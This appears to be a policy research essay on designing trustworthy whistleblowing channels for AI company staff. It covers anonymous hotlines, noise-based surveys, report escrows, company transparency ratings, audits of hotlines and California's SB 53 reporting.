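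Money may matter less to AI insiders than to people reporting fraud. Beri and Baker found apparently moral motives in at least 87% of their 30 cases and financial ones in 27%, although few of the people involved had any prospect of a reward. Insiders who aren't motivated by money may still want a lawyer. Lawyers for SEC whistleblowers can work without an upfront fee because they expect a share of an award, so an AI programme without awards would have to pay for legal help in some other way.

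## Which design changes have raised reporting in experiments?

The aviation reporting system changed in several ways at once, so its records can't show which change made pilots report more. In an experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of one feature by changing it for randomly chosen people and keeping everything else the same.

The evidence comes from experiments with people who read invented fraud cases, volunteers who played workplace games in laboratories, and garment workers in Bangladesh. No published experiment appears to have used AI company staff.

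### Anonymous hotlines and outside operators

In a typical scenario experiment, participants read a story about fraud at work and rate how likely they would be to report it. Researchers vary one detail of the story, such as whether the hotline is anonymous, and compare the ratings.

In *An examination of anonymous and non-anonymous fraud reporting channels*, Kaplan, Pany and colleagues (2012) varied what had happened after an earlier employee reported fraud by name. If the company had punished that employee or left the wrongdoer unpunished, participants were less willing to report by name but no less willing to report anonymously. If neither had happened, they were equally willing to report either way.

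On this evidence, an anonymous channel matters most at a company that has visibly mistreated a whistleblower. After the dismissals of October 2026, OpenAI's staff might therefore prefer the Integrity Line to a named complaint. But the earlier whistleblower in the story had given their name, so the result does not show how people react when a company has also searched for anonymous sources, as OpenAI reportedly has.

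Some reports to a new anonymous channel would have reached the company anyway. In another scenario experiment, people were less likely to use named channels when an anonymous one was available. A company that opens a hotline may mistake a shift between channels for an increase in reporting unless it also counts the concerns that reach managers.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether an outside operator helps. In *An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards* (Kaplan, Pany and colleagues, 2009), participants were more willing to use a hotline run by the company than one with stronger safeguards, including an outside operator. The researchers had expected the opposite. In a follow-up that changed only who ran the hotline, participants again preferred the company's own.

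In a later experiment, by contrast, lower-level employees were more willing to report to an outside operator. Knowing that other people had seen the wrongdoing also discouraged them less when the operator was external. This may be because junior staff trust their company less than senior staff do, but the two sets of experiments differ in other ways too, so an AI company can't assume that hiring a vendor such as NAVEX will increase reports.

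### Saying and doing

These experiments measure what people say they would do, and saying it carries no risk. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of the intention to blow the whistle. Of these, 54% used invented scenarios, 32% collected general views, and only 14% examined real events.

Real whistleblowers are hard to find. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, mentions a research team that needed four years to identify and contact 127 of them. Oelrich surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia and compared hypothetical reporting decisions with real ones. The same factors mattered in both, but fear of retaliation and company measures such as training had larger effects on real decisions.

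Scenario experiments may therefore identify the right factors but understate their effects. Kaplan and colleagues' finding about punished whistleblowers probably holds in real companies, where the effect could be larger. However, Oelrich's comparison was a survey, and people who have reported wrongdoing may differ from those who only imagine reporting it. The comparison also can't show who should run a hotline, because scenario experiments on that question have found effects in opposite directions.

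### Hiding real answers among false ones

Another approach, which economists call hard garbling, protects people by changing a set share of their recorded answers at random. Suppose an AI company asks all its staff, "In the past year, did you see a breach of our safety rules that nobody corrected?" The survey software records every "yes" correctly but changes a random 20% of "no" answers to "yes". Anyone whose recorded answer is "yes" can then say that the software changed it.

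Let r be the share of staff who answer "yes" and p the probability that the software changes a "no". The recorded share of "yes" answers is

r + (1 − r)p.

If r is 5% and p is 20%, the software records 5% + 95% × 20% = 24%. Only 5 of every 24 recorded "yes" answers are genuine, or about 21%. The company can still work out the true share by reversing the formula:

r = (recorded share − p) / (1 − p) = (24% − 20%) / 80% = 5%.

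More noise protects each person better but makes the estimate less precise. The table assumes that 1,000 people answer, 5% of them say "yes", and the software treats each "no" independently. The last column gives the standard deviation of the error the noise adds.

| Share of "no" answers changed | Recorded "yes" answers | Chance that a recorded "yes" is genuine | Typical error in the 5% estimate |
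|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 100% | None |
| 1% | 6% | 84% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 20% | 24% | 21% | 1.5 percentage points |
| 50% | 52.5% | 10% | 3.1 percentage points |

The protection is weaker for someone already under suspicion. With p at 20%, a person who said "yes" is five times as likely to have a "yes" recorded as one who said "no". If an investigator already thinks there is a 31% chance that a particular employee said "yes", a recorded "yes" raises that estimate to 69%.

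In an older method, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, respondents add the noise themselves. Each person privately rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 or 2 whatever the truth is, and answers honestly otherwise. But a nervous person who rolls a 1 or 2 may say "no" anyway. If everyone with nothing to report does this, every "yes" is genuine, and the protection disappears. Hard garbling avoids this because the software adds the false answers, but respondents have to trust that it does.

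*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) compared these methods in laboratory experiments. Hard garbling produced better information than direct questions, as the paper's theory predicted, and the older method did better than predicted. A small number of false accusations persisted and slightly biased the results.

### The test in Bangladeshi garment factories

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory. The researchers worked with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, which employs more than 25,000 people, to find out how its managers treated workers.

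Interviewers from a local university institute telephoned 2,245 workers at two factories, outside working hours. They asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically hurt or sexually harassed them in the past year. Workers answered "yes" or "no" to each question without describing what had happened. For about half the workers, chosen at random, the system recorded their answers unchanged. For the rest, it changed 20% of "no" answers to "yes", and the interviewer explained this to them beforehand.

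| Type of harassment | "Yes" to direct questions | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

The increases exclude the false answers that the system added. The percentage-point increases are a better guide than the relative ones, because only about six of the roughly 400 workers in the comparison group reported physical harassment and seven reported sexual harassment. With a baseline that small, a few more reports would have changed the relative increases a lot.

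Hard garbling probably increased reporting of all three kinds of harassment, but the size of each increase is uncertain, even in percentage points. In a later presentation, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) calculated the uncertainty with the method they had originally planned, which gives larger margins of error than those in their 2023 paper. The resulting 95% range for each effect runs from about 1 percentage point or less to more than 8.

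The experiment also tested two simpler ways to reassure workers. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies first, and some did not ask which team the worker was on or who supervised them. Neither change clearly increased reporting. The friendly conversation may have discouraged men from reporting, perhaps because all the interviewers were women.

Not asking workers which team they were on had a weak effect on reporting. This matters for AI companies because hotlines such as OpenAI's also rely on promises to collect less identifying data. But the interviewers had called workers on the workers' own phones, so leaving out one question may not have made them feel anonymous.

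Most workers seem to have understood the noise, since only 8.8% got at least one of two test questions about it wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted those workers as having said "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 percentage points. Interviewers also asked everyone, without noise, whether a supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers in the hard-garbling group were no more likely to say "yes", which suggests that the method had not simply made them more trusting.

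Reassurance may still have helped, since interviewers told the hard-garbling group that it was "safe to report an issue". Boudreau and colleagues suggest testing this by repeating those words while changing only one answer in 100. That rate gives almost no cover, as the first table shows, so if it worked as well as the 20% rate, the words would be the likely reason. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a follow-up trial that will compare higher and lower garbling rates, with a target of about 5,377 workers. The trial's registration lists no results yet.

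Nobody could check whether the additional "yes" answers were true. The effect was not consistently larger among workers with at least eight years of schooling, who had the most to gain from a false accusation because they could hope to become supervisors. Workers also had little reason to lie, because the company would receive only combined results. They could have more reason if the answers affected a supervisor's promotion. Supervisors might also retaliate more harshly once they could no longer tell who had reported them.

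### What noise could do for an AI company

Hard garbling suits a regular survey that asks everyone the same "yes" or "no" question. If the estimated share of staff who had seen an uncorrected breach rose from 1% to 5%, an AI company could audit its recent releases. But it could not fairly discipline anyone over a single recorded "yes", because it would not know whether the person had actually given that answer.

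If the software decided at random, separately for each person, whether to record "yes" regardless of their answer, the count in a company of 5,000 would typically be off by about 35 people. The survey could easily miss a skipped test that only 12 people knew about. Boudreau and colleagues reduced this error by fixing in advance how many answers the system would turn into "yes". An AI company could have the software choose exactly 1,000 of its 5,000 staff at random and record "yes" for them whatever they answer.

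If everyone responds and one other person says "yes", the total is 1,001. The company then knows that somebody has reported a breach, but it could be any of those 1,001 people. If there is only one witness, there is a 20% chance that the software had already chosen them, in which case the total stays at 1,000 and the company learns nothing. One careless or dishonest answer would also bring the total to 1,001, so the company would have reason to look for a breach but no proof that one happened.

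The company should not report such totals for small teams. If the software chooses exactly two people in a team of ten and the total is three, at least one of those three must have said "yes", and a manager with a list of the recorded answers would have only three suspects.

The method can't protect a detailed account of one event. Software can change a "no" to a "yes", but it can't generate a convincing false report that a particular model was released without its cyberattack test. Investigators would waste time on the false reports, and the real one would stand out because its details matched the company's records. An engineer who knows about the missing test still needs a hotline or a lawyer, and can still be anonymous only among the people who knew those details. The company could at least learn from a survey that there is something to look for.

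### Waiting for a second report

Some people would report a problem if they knew a colleague would too. Mark MacGann, who gave journalists more than 100,000 records about Uber in 2022, had waited many months for other concerned colleagues to come forward, according to GIJN.

In harassment cases, the first person to complain often suffers the strongest attacks, and those who complain later face accusations of copying (Women in Astronomy, 2014). The first person also cannot know whether anyone else will speak up.

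In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ayres and Unkovic proposed a system in which someone leaves a complaint about a person with a trusted intermediary, who sends it to the authorities only if at least one more complaint about that person arrives.

An engineer at an AI company could deposit a report about a skipped safety test with a service that holds it until a colleague reports the same test. If a colleague does so three weeks later, the service releases both reports together, so neither person has to go first. Each report shows the date it was deposited, and each person wrote without seeing the other's account, so it is hard to argue that one copied the other. If no colleague comes forward, the company never learns that the engineer wrote anything.

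The nonprofit Sexual Health Innovations built on this proposal to develop Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault on college campuses (Marginal Revolution, *Conditional assurance contracts for reporting sexual assault*, 2014). Its matching tool compares unique identifiers of the accused, so that two students who name the same person can find out that they are not alone. Callisto shows that such a system can be built, but it is unclear how much it increases reporting, because figures on its use are hard to find and nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of campuses with and without it.

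Psst loosely modelled its digital safe on Callisto's. An employee can deposit information anonymously and wait for a match with a colleague. In Psst's first year, the system found at least one match. Jennifer Gibson of Psst told GIJN that the service needed to make more people aware of the feature.

Gibson has also noticed that whistleblowers hold fewer big pieces of evidence than they used to. Matching could help with this too. One engineer might know that a test never ran, while a colleague in another team has the message approving the release. Neither could prove much alone, but together they could show that managers approved the release without the test.

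Matching concerns is harder than matching names. One person may write that "the cyber evaluation never ran" and another that "we shipped without the red-team results", and both may mean the same release. Having someone read both reports to check would mean unsealing them, so the service could instead ask each person for a few fixed facts, such as the model's name and release date, and compare only those.

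### When only one person knows

Escrow fails if there is only one witness, because the second report it needs never arrives. It can also do worse than an ordinary hotline when there are only a few witnesses. Suppose each person who knows about a skipped test has a 2% chance of reporting it directly and, because escrow feels safer, a 10% chance of depositing a report there, and that everyone decides independently. These percentages are invented to illustrate how much the number of witnesses matters.

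| People who know | Chance of at least one direct report | Chance of at least two reports in escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 12 | 22% | 34% |
| 40 | 55% | 92% |

With 12 witnesses, escrow brings more cases to light than a hotline only if it raises each person's chance of reporting from 2% to more than about 7%. It could bring fewer to light if people who would have used the hotline wait for a match instead.

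The factory survey offers some evidence on how often a second report would arrive. Of the teams where at least one surveyed worker reported threats, 17% had a second worker who did. The figure was 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that victims are often isolated and that a rule requiring several complaints would miss most cases.

Their figures probably exaggerate the isolation, because the calculation used about seven surveyed workers per team, while teams had 53 members on average. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that 7.7% of workers reported sexual harassment under hard garbling. At that rate, a team of 53 would have about four workers reporting harassment, and an escrow service open to the whole team could match some of them. But teams typically have two supervisors, so the four might not all accuse the same one.

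The number of matches also depends on what counts as a match. An earlier draft by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022), with somewhat different estimates, combined all three kinds of harassment. Of the teams with at least one report of any kind, 57% had a second, compared with 13.5% for physical harassment alone. An escrow service for AI insiders would similarly find more matches if it compared all concerns about the same release, not just those about the same test. But it might then reveal the engineer's report because a colleague had an unrelated complaint about the release.

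An engineer who is the only witness needs a different condition for sending the report. The engineer could tell the service to send it after 60 days even without a matching report, or to pass it to a lawyer immediately if a dangerous release is only days away.

### Rewards, protection and false reports

Pope and Lee (2012) found that a financial reward could increase people's stated willingness to report questionable acts and to give their names, while an anonymous channel made no difference. That fits Kaplan and colleagues' result for companies where nobody had treated an earlier whistleblower badly. The finding also suggests that rewards could be useful in AI, because investigators can question a named witness more easily. However, unlike some AI insiders, the participants were not giving up shares worth millions of dollars.

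*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants played employers who could break the rules, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. Legally protecting employees from retaliation led to more reports of misbehaviour. But some of the reports were unfounded, which gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, so protection deterred employers less than it otherwise could have.

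An earlier version of the experiment compared protecting employees who believed their employer had broken the rules with protecting only those who had facts to support the claim. Requiring facts produced better reporting and deterrence.

A law that protects only people who turn out to be right would be risky for AI insiders, who often see only part of the evidence. An engineer may find no record of a required test without knowing that another team ran it. Under such a law, the engineer would have good reason to stay quiet. Mistaken reports would also do less harm at an AI company, which can check whether a test exists much more easily than a prosecutor can investigate fraud. Protecting people who make honest mistakes but not those who lie, as OpenAI's policy does, is probably a better compromise than requiring proof.

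Encouraging reports does little if nothing happens to the people who broke the rules. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which the punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant. Almost nobody used the reporting system, and misconduct was more common with it than without it. The participants may have learned from the lack of reports that they could break the rules safely. Managers at an AI company could learn the same if it opens a hotline but never delays a release or corrects a breach.

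## What could a channel prove about itself before anyone needs it?

An insider has to decide whether to trust a channel before seeing how it handles their report. The operator can provide evidence in advance, but it only helps if it addresses the insider's doubts. For example, even a flawless security audit won't reassure an engineer who expects the company to read their report and do nothing.

| What the insider doubts | Evidence that would help | Who could produce it | How it could mislead |
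|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the report is untraceable | Published code and a security audit of the running system | An outside security firm | The audit covers the tool, not the company's document logs or the wording of the report |
| Whether anyone will act | Number of reports and what changed as a result | The company, with an auditor checking a sample | A "resolved" case may be one that somebody closed without changing anything |
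| Whether the company will punish them | Pay, promotions and departures of past reporters | An outside body with access to personnel records | Numbers are small, and anonymous reporters are missing |
| Whether the operator is independent | A published contract that the company cannot end alone | The company and the operator | The operator may still depend on the company's money |

An auditor could test OpenAI's claim that it cannot access the metadata of anonymous reports. The auditor could send 20 messages to the Integrity Line from known network addresses, then search the systems of OpenAI and its supplier, EQS Group, for those addresses. A single match would disprove the claim. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because the auditor may have missed a backup, and a technician could switch on logging the following week. If the operator publishes its code, the auditor should also visit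 the server, preferably unannounced, to check that it runs that code.

Outcome figures need careful definitions. If a company announces that it received 80 reports and resolved 76, readers cannot tell whether it fixed the problems or merely closed the files. Readers would learn more if the company published how many concerns it confirmed and how many led to a repeated test, a delayed release or a corrected public statement. An auditor could then pick ten closed cases at random and check whether the reported changes happened.

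Punishment is harder to measure because much of it may be mild. One insider quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page for openness about whistleblowing, expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, not dismissal. A follow-up would therefore have to count who left and compare reporters' pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues.

If 40 people report by name in a year and 10% of similar colleagues leave within the next twelve months, four departures among the 40 would be normal. Eight would be suspicious, because the chance of eight or more is only about 4% if reporters leave at the usual rate. Six would prove little, since six or more would happen by luck about one year in five. A high count could also have another cause, because unhappy people may be more likely both to report and to leave. An outside body should make the comparison, because reporters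 would be at risk if the personnel department held a list of their names. That body could question anonymous reporters only through the inbox, which many never reopen.

Hiring an outside vendor does little to show independence. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, found that outside firms ran more than 90% of the telephone hotlines at a sample of large US companies, while the companies themselves appeared to do most of the investigating. A vendor that the company can replace next year has good reason to please it. A five-year contract that the company could end early only with a regulator's consent would be better evidence, though the vendor might still become more cautious as renewal approached. If several companies paid into a common fund, no single company could decide whether the vendor stayed in business.

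### How much AI companies disclose

AIWI grades companies on how much they publicly disclose about their whistleblowing systems, not on how good the systems are. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy and where to send a complaint. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including who and what it covers, how investigations work, how long they take and which authorities people may approach. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, including the number and outcomes of reports, the share that are anonymous, complaints of retaliation, how many people who filed reports have since left, and whether staff know and trust the system.

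No AI company has reached Level 2. AIWI rates only OpenAI at Level 1, but its rating of Anthropic is out of date because Anthropic published its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025. The table below takes that policy into account and applies AIWI's definitions to three Chinese companies that AIWI does not rate. The evidence on what is public and the scores in the last column come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July.

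| Company | AIWI level | What outsiders can read | Policy quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1, but only for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | The policy on those breaches | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 1 | Its policy on raising concerns | 5.4 |
| Meta | 0 | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | 0 | A statement that protections exist | 1.0 |
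| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | Alibaba's code of ethics | 0.5 |
| Mistral | 0 | A statement that it has a policy and an anonymous channel | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | None | Nothing found | 0 |
| Z.ai | None | Nothing found | 0 |

Companies in other industries already publish some of what AIWI is asking for. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics about whistleblowing cases. AIWI's founder told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

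### What the Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has three indicators for whistleblowing: how much of the policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. These make up most of the governance section, which also covers company structure. A panel of seven outside experts gave Anthropic a B in that section, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and failed the other four companies.

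The policy score is an average across five groups of criteria, with 29 items in all. One group covers most of the evidence that a system works in practice: effectiveness metrics, secure case records, rules for deleting data, staff training and independent certification. Eight of the nine companies scored zero on every item in that group. Meta scored 10 for training and zero for the rest. All nine also scored zero on monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. The institute gives zero when it has no information, so some companies may do these things without disclosing them, but that doesn't help an insider decide whether to trust them.

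Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous communication, although OpenAI describes a two-way inbox and scored 10 on the same item in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 ratings. OpenAI scored 10 and Anthropic zero for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but OpenAI's policy describes no such channel, and Anthropic's has a special rule for reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer. Changing either item by ten points would move a company's overall score by 0.25, nearly the whole gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

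Anthropic's scores for effectiveness metrics and independent certification also fell from 7 and 8 in 2025 to zero in 2026, even though it published its policy in between. Anthropic may have dropped a commitment, or the graders may have applied a different standard.

### Why a record of cases is better evidence than a policy

A good policy is easy to write, and a company that intends to punish whistleblowers can publish the same text as one that intends to protect them. Suppose an insider thinks a company has a 50% chance of being trustworthy, and that 90% of trustworthy companies and 70% of untrustworthy ones would publish a good policy. Reading the company's good policy should raise the insider's estimate only to 56%.

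Now suppose the company once delayed a release because of an employee's report and promoted that employee a year later. If 30% of trustworthy companies have such a case on record but only 3% of untrustworthy ones do, the estimated chance that the company is trustworthy rises from 50% to 91%. These percentages are hypothetical, but the delay is better evidence because the company had to give something up.

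Meta shows how far policy and practice can differ. The institute gave it full marks for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation. But Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach, against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a memoir about the company. The institute concluded that this and other suppression of dissent undermined Meta's reasonable policy scores. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who scored twelve companies' safety rules in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also warned that documented commitments may not match what companies do.

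Records can also mislead. The institute found no reported incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but journalists and courts may have learned less about those companies. Its entry for Google includes Victoria Woodall, a sales employee who said the company had made her redundant for whistleblowing, although a judge dismissed all three of her claims. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, four months before OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

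The institute's own standard for a good record avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely only on press reports. The standard is a staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years.

### What happened when a researcher tried the hotlines

Outsiders can check some parts of a hotline before a real case arises. In 2017, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School randomly sampled 250 of the 685 companies that met his criteria in two indexes of large and medium-sized US firms. He called the hotlines, opened the web forms and noted anything that would stop a person from reporting. Over two months, he also sent companies four invented questions in random order, by web form or email, and checked for replies after two weeks. None of the results are specific to AI companies.

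The questions covered possible bribery, financial manipulation, harassment and discrimination. One was about a city council member who wanted to use the company's car park for their child's school and could later influence planning decisions that affected the company. Another was about a delay in handling invoices.

Soltes never said he was an employee, but he let companies assume it. If a form made him choose, he left the selection on "employee" but added that he did not want to give his actual position. He wrote the messages as questions so that no company would start an expensive investigation into something that had never happened. His university's lawyers worried about misrepresentation, and he agreed not to name the companies.

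One-fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line, an email address that bounced messages or a link to the wrong page. The true share may be higher, because 19 companies put their hotline details behind a login and their hotlines could not be tested. At one company, the employee who answered told the caller it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an "anonymous" report. Another company's anonymous reporting address accepted messages only from identifiable company email accounts.

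Hotlines that worked usually answered, with more than 90% of companies replying in time. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), the published version of the study, puts the share that did not at about 10%. The quality of the replies varied. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer about the car park without asking for more details, roughly half approved the request and half refused it.

Soltes could not see what companies did after they replied. He quotes an audit manager at ADT, a security company, who found that staff had failed to investigate at least seven hotline calls about one theft scheme over two years. The company lost more than $100,000. Acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. A test that measured only access and replies could have missed this failure.

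### How an AI company could test its own hotline

An AI company could go further than Soltes, because its board can authorise test reports, which have invented content and check how a channel behaves. An employee should not send one without written authorisation, since OpenAI's policy, for example, does not protect people who knowingly make false reports. A test could work as follows:

1. The board hires an outside tester and tells only two independent directors when the tests will take place.
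2. The tester reports an invented problem, such as a missing test result for an old model, without accusing a real person. The report mentions a made-up file name that appears nowhere else.
3. The tester saves the access code, returns on set days and answers any questions.
4. An auditor looks for attempts to identify the author, such as a search for the made-up file name, a request for access logs or questions to staff about who might have written the report.
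5. After 30 days, or sooner if the operator is about to act against somebody, the tester reveals that the report was a test. The operator then leaves it out of the published figures.

A legitimate investigator may search for the file too, so the auditor has to find out the reason for each search. The test should count a breach only if someone tries to identify the author or shows the report to someone who should not see it. It should count late replies separately.

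If every report has the same chance p of a breach and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the breach rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 60 tests without a breach, the upper bound on the breach rate is about 3/60, or 5%, and after 300 it is about 1%. If the auditor would notice only half the breaches, both bounds double, to 10% and 2%.

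Even 60 tests would be a lot for one company. At the rates NAVEX reports for other industries, a company of 5,000 people would receive about 83 real reports a year, of which only 0.57 would be about product safety. If the board added 12 invented safety reports a year, about 95% of all safety reports would be tests, and investigators might stop taking safety reports seriously. It would be better to spread the tests over several subjects and hold staff to the same standard for every report.

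A few tests can still find common faults. If a hotline fails one time in five, 14 tests have a 96% chance of catching at least one failure. An obstacle that affects everyone, such as a broken link, would show up on the first attempt.

### Reports that threaten the leadership

These bounds apply only to reports like the ones in the tests. An operator has nothing to gain by exposing someone who reported missing paperwork for an old model. But if someone accuses the chief executive of hiding a failed test, senior people could lose their jobs, and they may pressure the operator to reveal who it was. The breach rate could be close to zero for routine reports and 50% for reports about the chief executive.

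If only three of the 60 tests concerned senior leaders, the 57 routine tests could not lower the upper bound on the breach rate for reports about leaders. That bound would be 63%, because at that rate three tests in a row would still pass 5% of the time.

Sending 60 invented accusations against the chief executive wouldn't solve this. The chief executive would know they were false and might guess they were tests, while a true accusation would be far more threatening. Staff could also come to believe a false one. And the danger may lie outside the hotline. At Barclays, the compliance team might well have passed such a test, but the chief executive bypassed the team.

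For this kind of report, an insider needs evidence about who could stop the chief executive from identifying them. The company could publish a rule that security staff must refuse any order to identify a reporter and must tell an independent director about the order. It could also have an outside auditor review every search the security team runs for the source of a document. The auditor could check that the rule and the search records exist, but not whether staff would refuse if the chief executive gave the order in person.

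### What California will publish from 2027

From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must send the state legislature and governor a yearly report on the disclosures the office has received and reviewed from AI company employees under SB 53. The report will contain only anonymised totals, and must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

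The attorney general's report under SB 53 should provide an official but incomplete figure for at least one outside channel. It may leave out engineers who report a broken law but don't work on safety risks, and it won't cover reports to the companies' own hotlines. SB 53 also doesn't require the attorney general to explain what happened after each disclosure, so the report may do little to reassure people who think reporting is pointless.

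According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state's emergency services office runs a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. The office will produce its own yearly summary of the incidents it reviews, so an insider who uses the portal instead of writing to the attorney general may be missing from the total for employees.

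A list of disclosures could expose the people who made them if it covers only a few companies. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two companies publicly known to be frontier developers under the act, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose the attorney general lists seven disclosures, including one about loss of control over a model. A company that had such an incident that year would suspect the disclosure was about its own model. If only 12 employees knew about the incident, the company would suspect that one of them had gone to the state.

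If the attorney general wrote "fewer than five" instead of "one", readers could still work out the number from the other figures. For example, if the total is seven and the other categories add up to six, the hidden number must be one. Hiding a second category, merging several or publishing only the total would give better protection, but would also tell insiders less about whether other people had reported concerns like theirs.

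### What to do first, in order of cost

The easiest step is to have all new staff practice using the reporting form in their first week. If this drill took ten minutes, 1,000 new employees would spend about 170 hours on it. SB 53 already requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, so a company could add the drill to that notice.

Everyone should take part in practice, because volunteers might stand out. According to AIWI, at least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. The benefits of practice are plausible but unproven.

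The operator could invite harmless questions, such as "Who would read a complaint about the chief executive?" This would take a little more staff time, but people would learn how quickly and clearly the operator answers before they risked sending a report. If the operator published the answers, employees who were afraid to ask would benefit too. Soltes's study shows that most large companies' hotlines answer questions, but it doesn't show that people who ask one are more willing to send a report later. Questions should stay general, because a specific one could help identify who sent a later report on the same subject.

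Test reports cost more because they require an outside tester and investigators' time. Soltes has tried the basic method on nearly 250 companies and found faults that many of them could have fixed in an afternoon. Using test reports to catch attempts to identify a report's author is only a plausible extension of his method. A company could begin with about 14 test reports and publish the failures as well as the successes.

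Publishing figures takes little work if the company already keeps good records, but it invites criticism and can expose reporters when the numbers are small. The Dutch companies show that publishing is feasible, but they don't show that it makes employees trust the system. AI companies could ask an outside body to publish combined figures, which would make individual reporters harder to identify. This would also hide which company ignores its reports, so each company should publish its own totals once they are large enough to protect reporters.

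An outside audit is the most expensive step because the auditor needs access to servers, case files, personnel records and the security team's searches. It is also the only step that could check both the promises about metadata and what happened to people who reported. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve safety frameworks and gave seven of them zero for internal audit, so most AI companies would be starting from very little. A regulator or a common fund should choose the auditor, because an auditor the company can replace has the same reason to please the company as a hotline vendor does. Audits are routine in finance, but nobody appears to have tested whether a clean audit would make AI insiders more willing to report.
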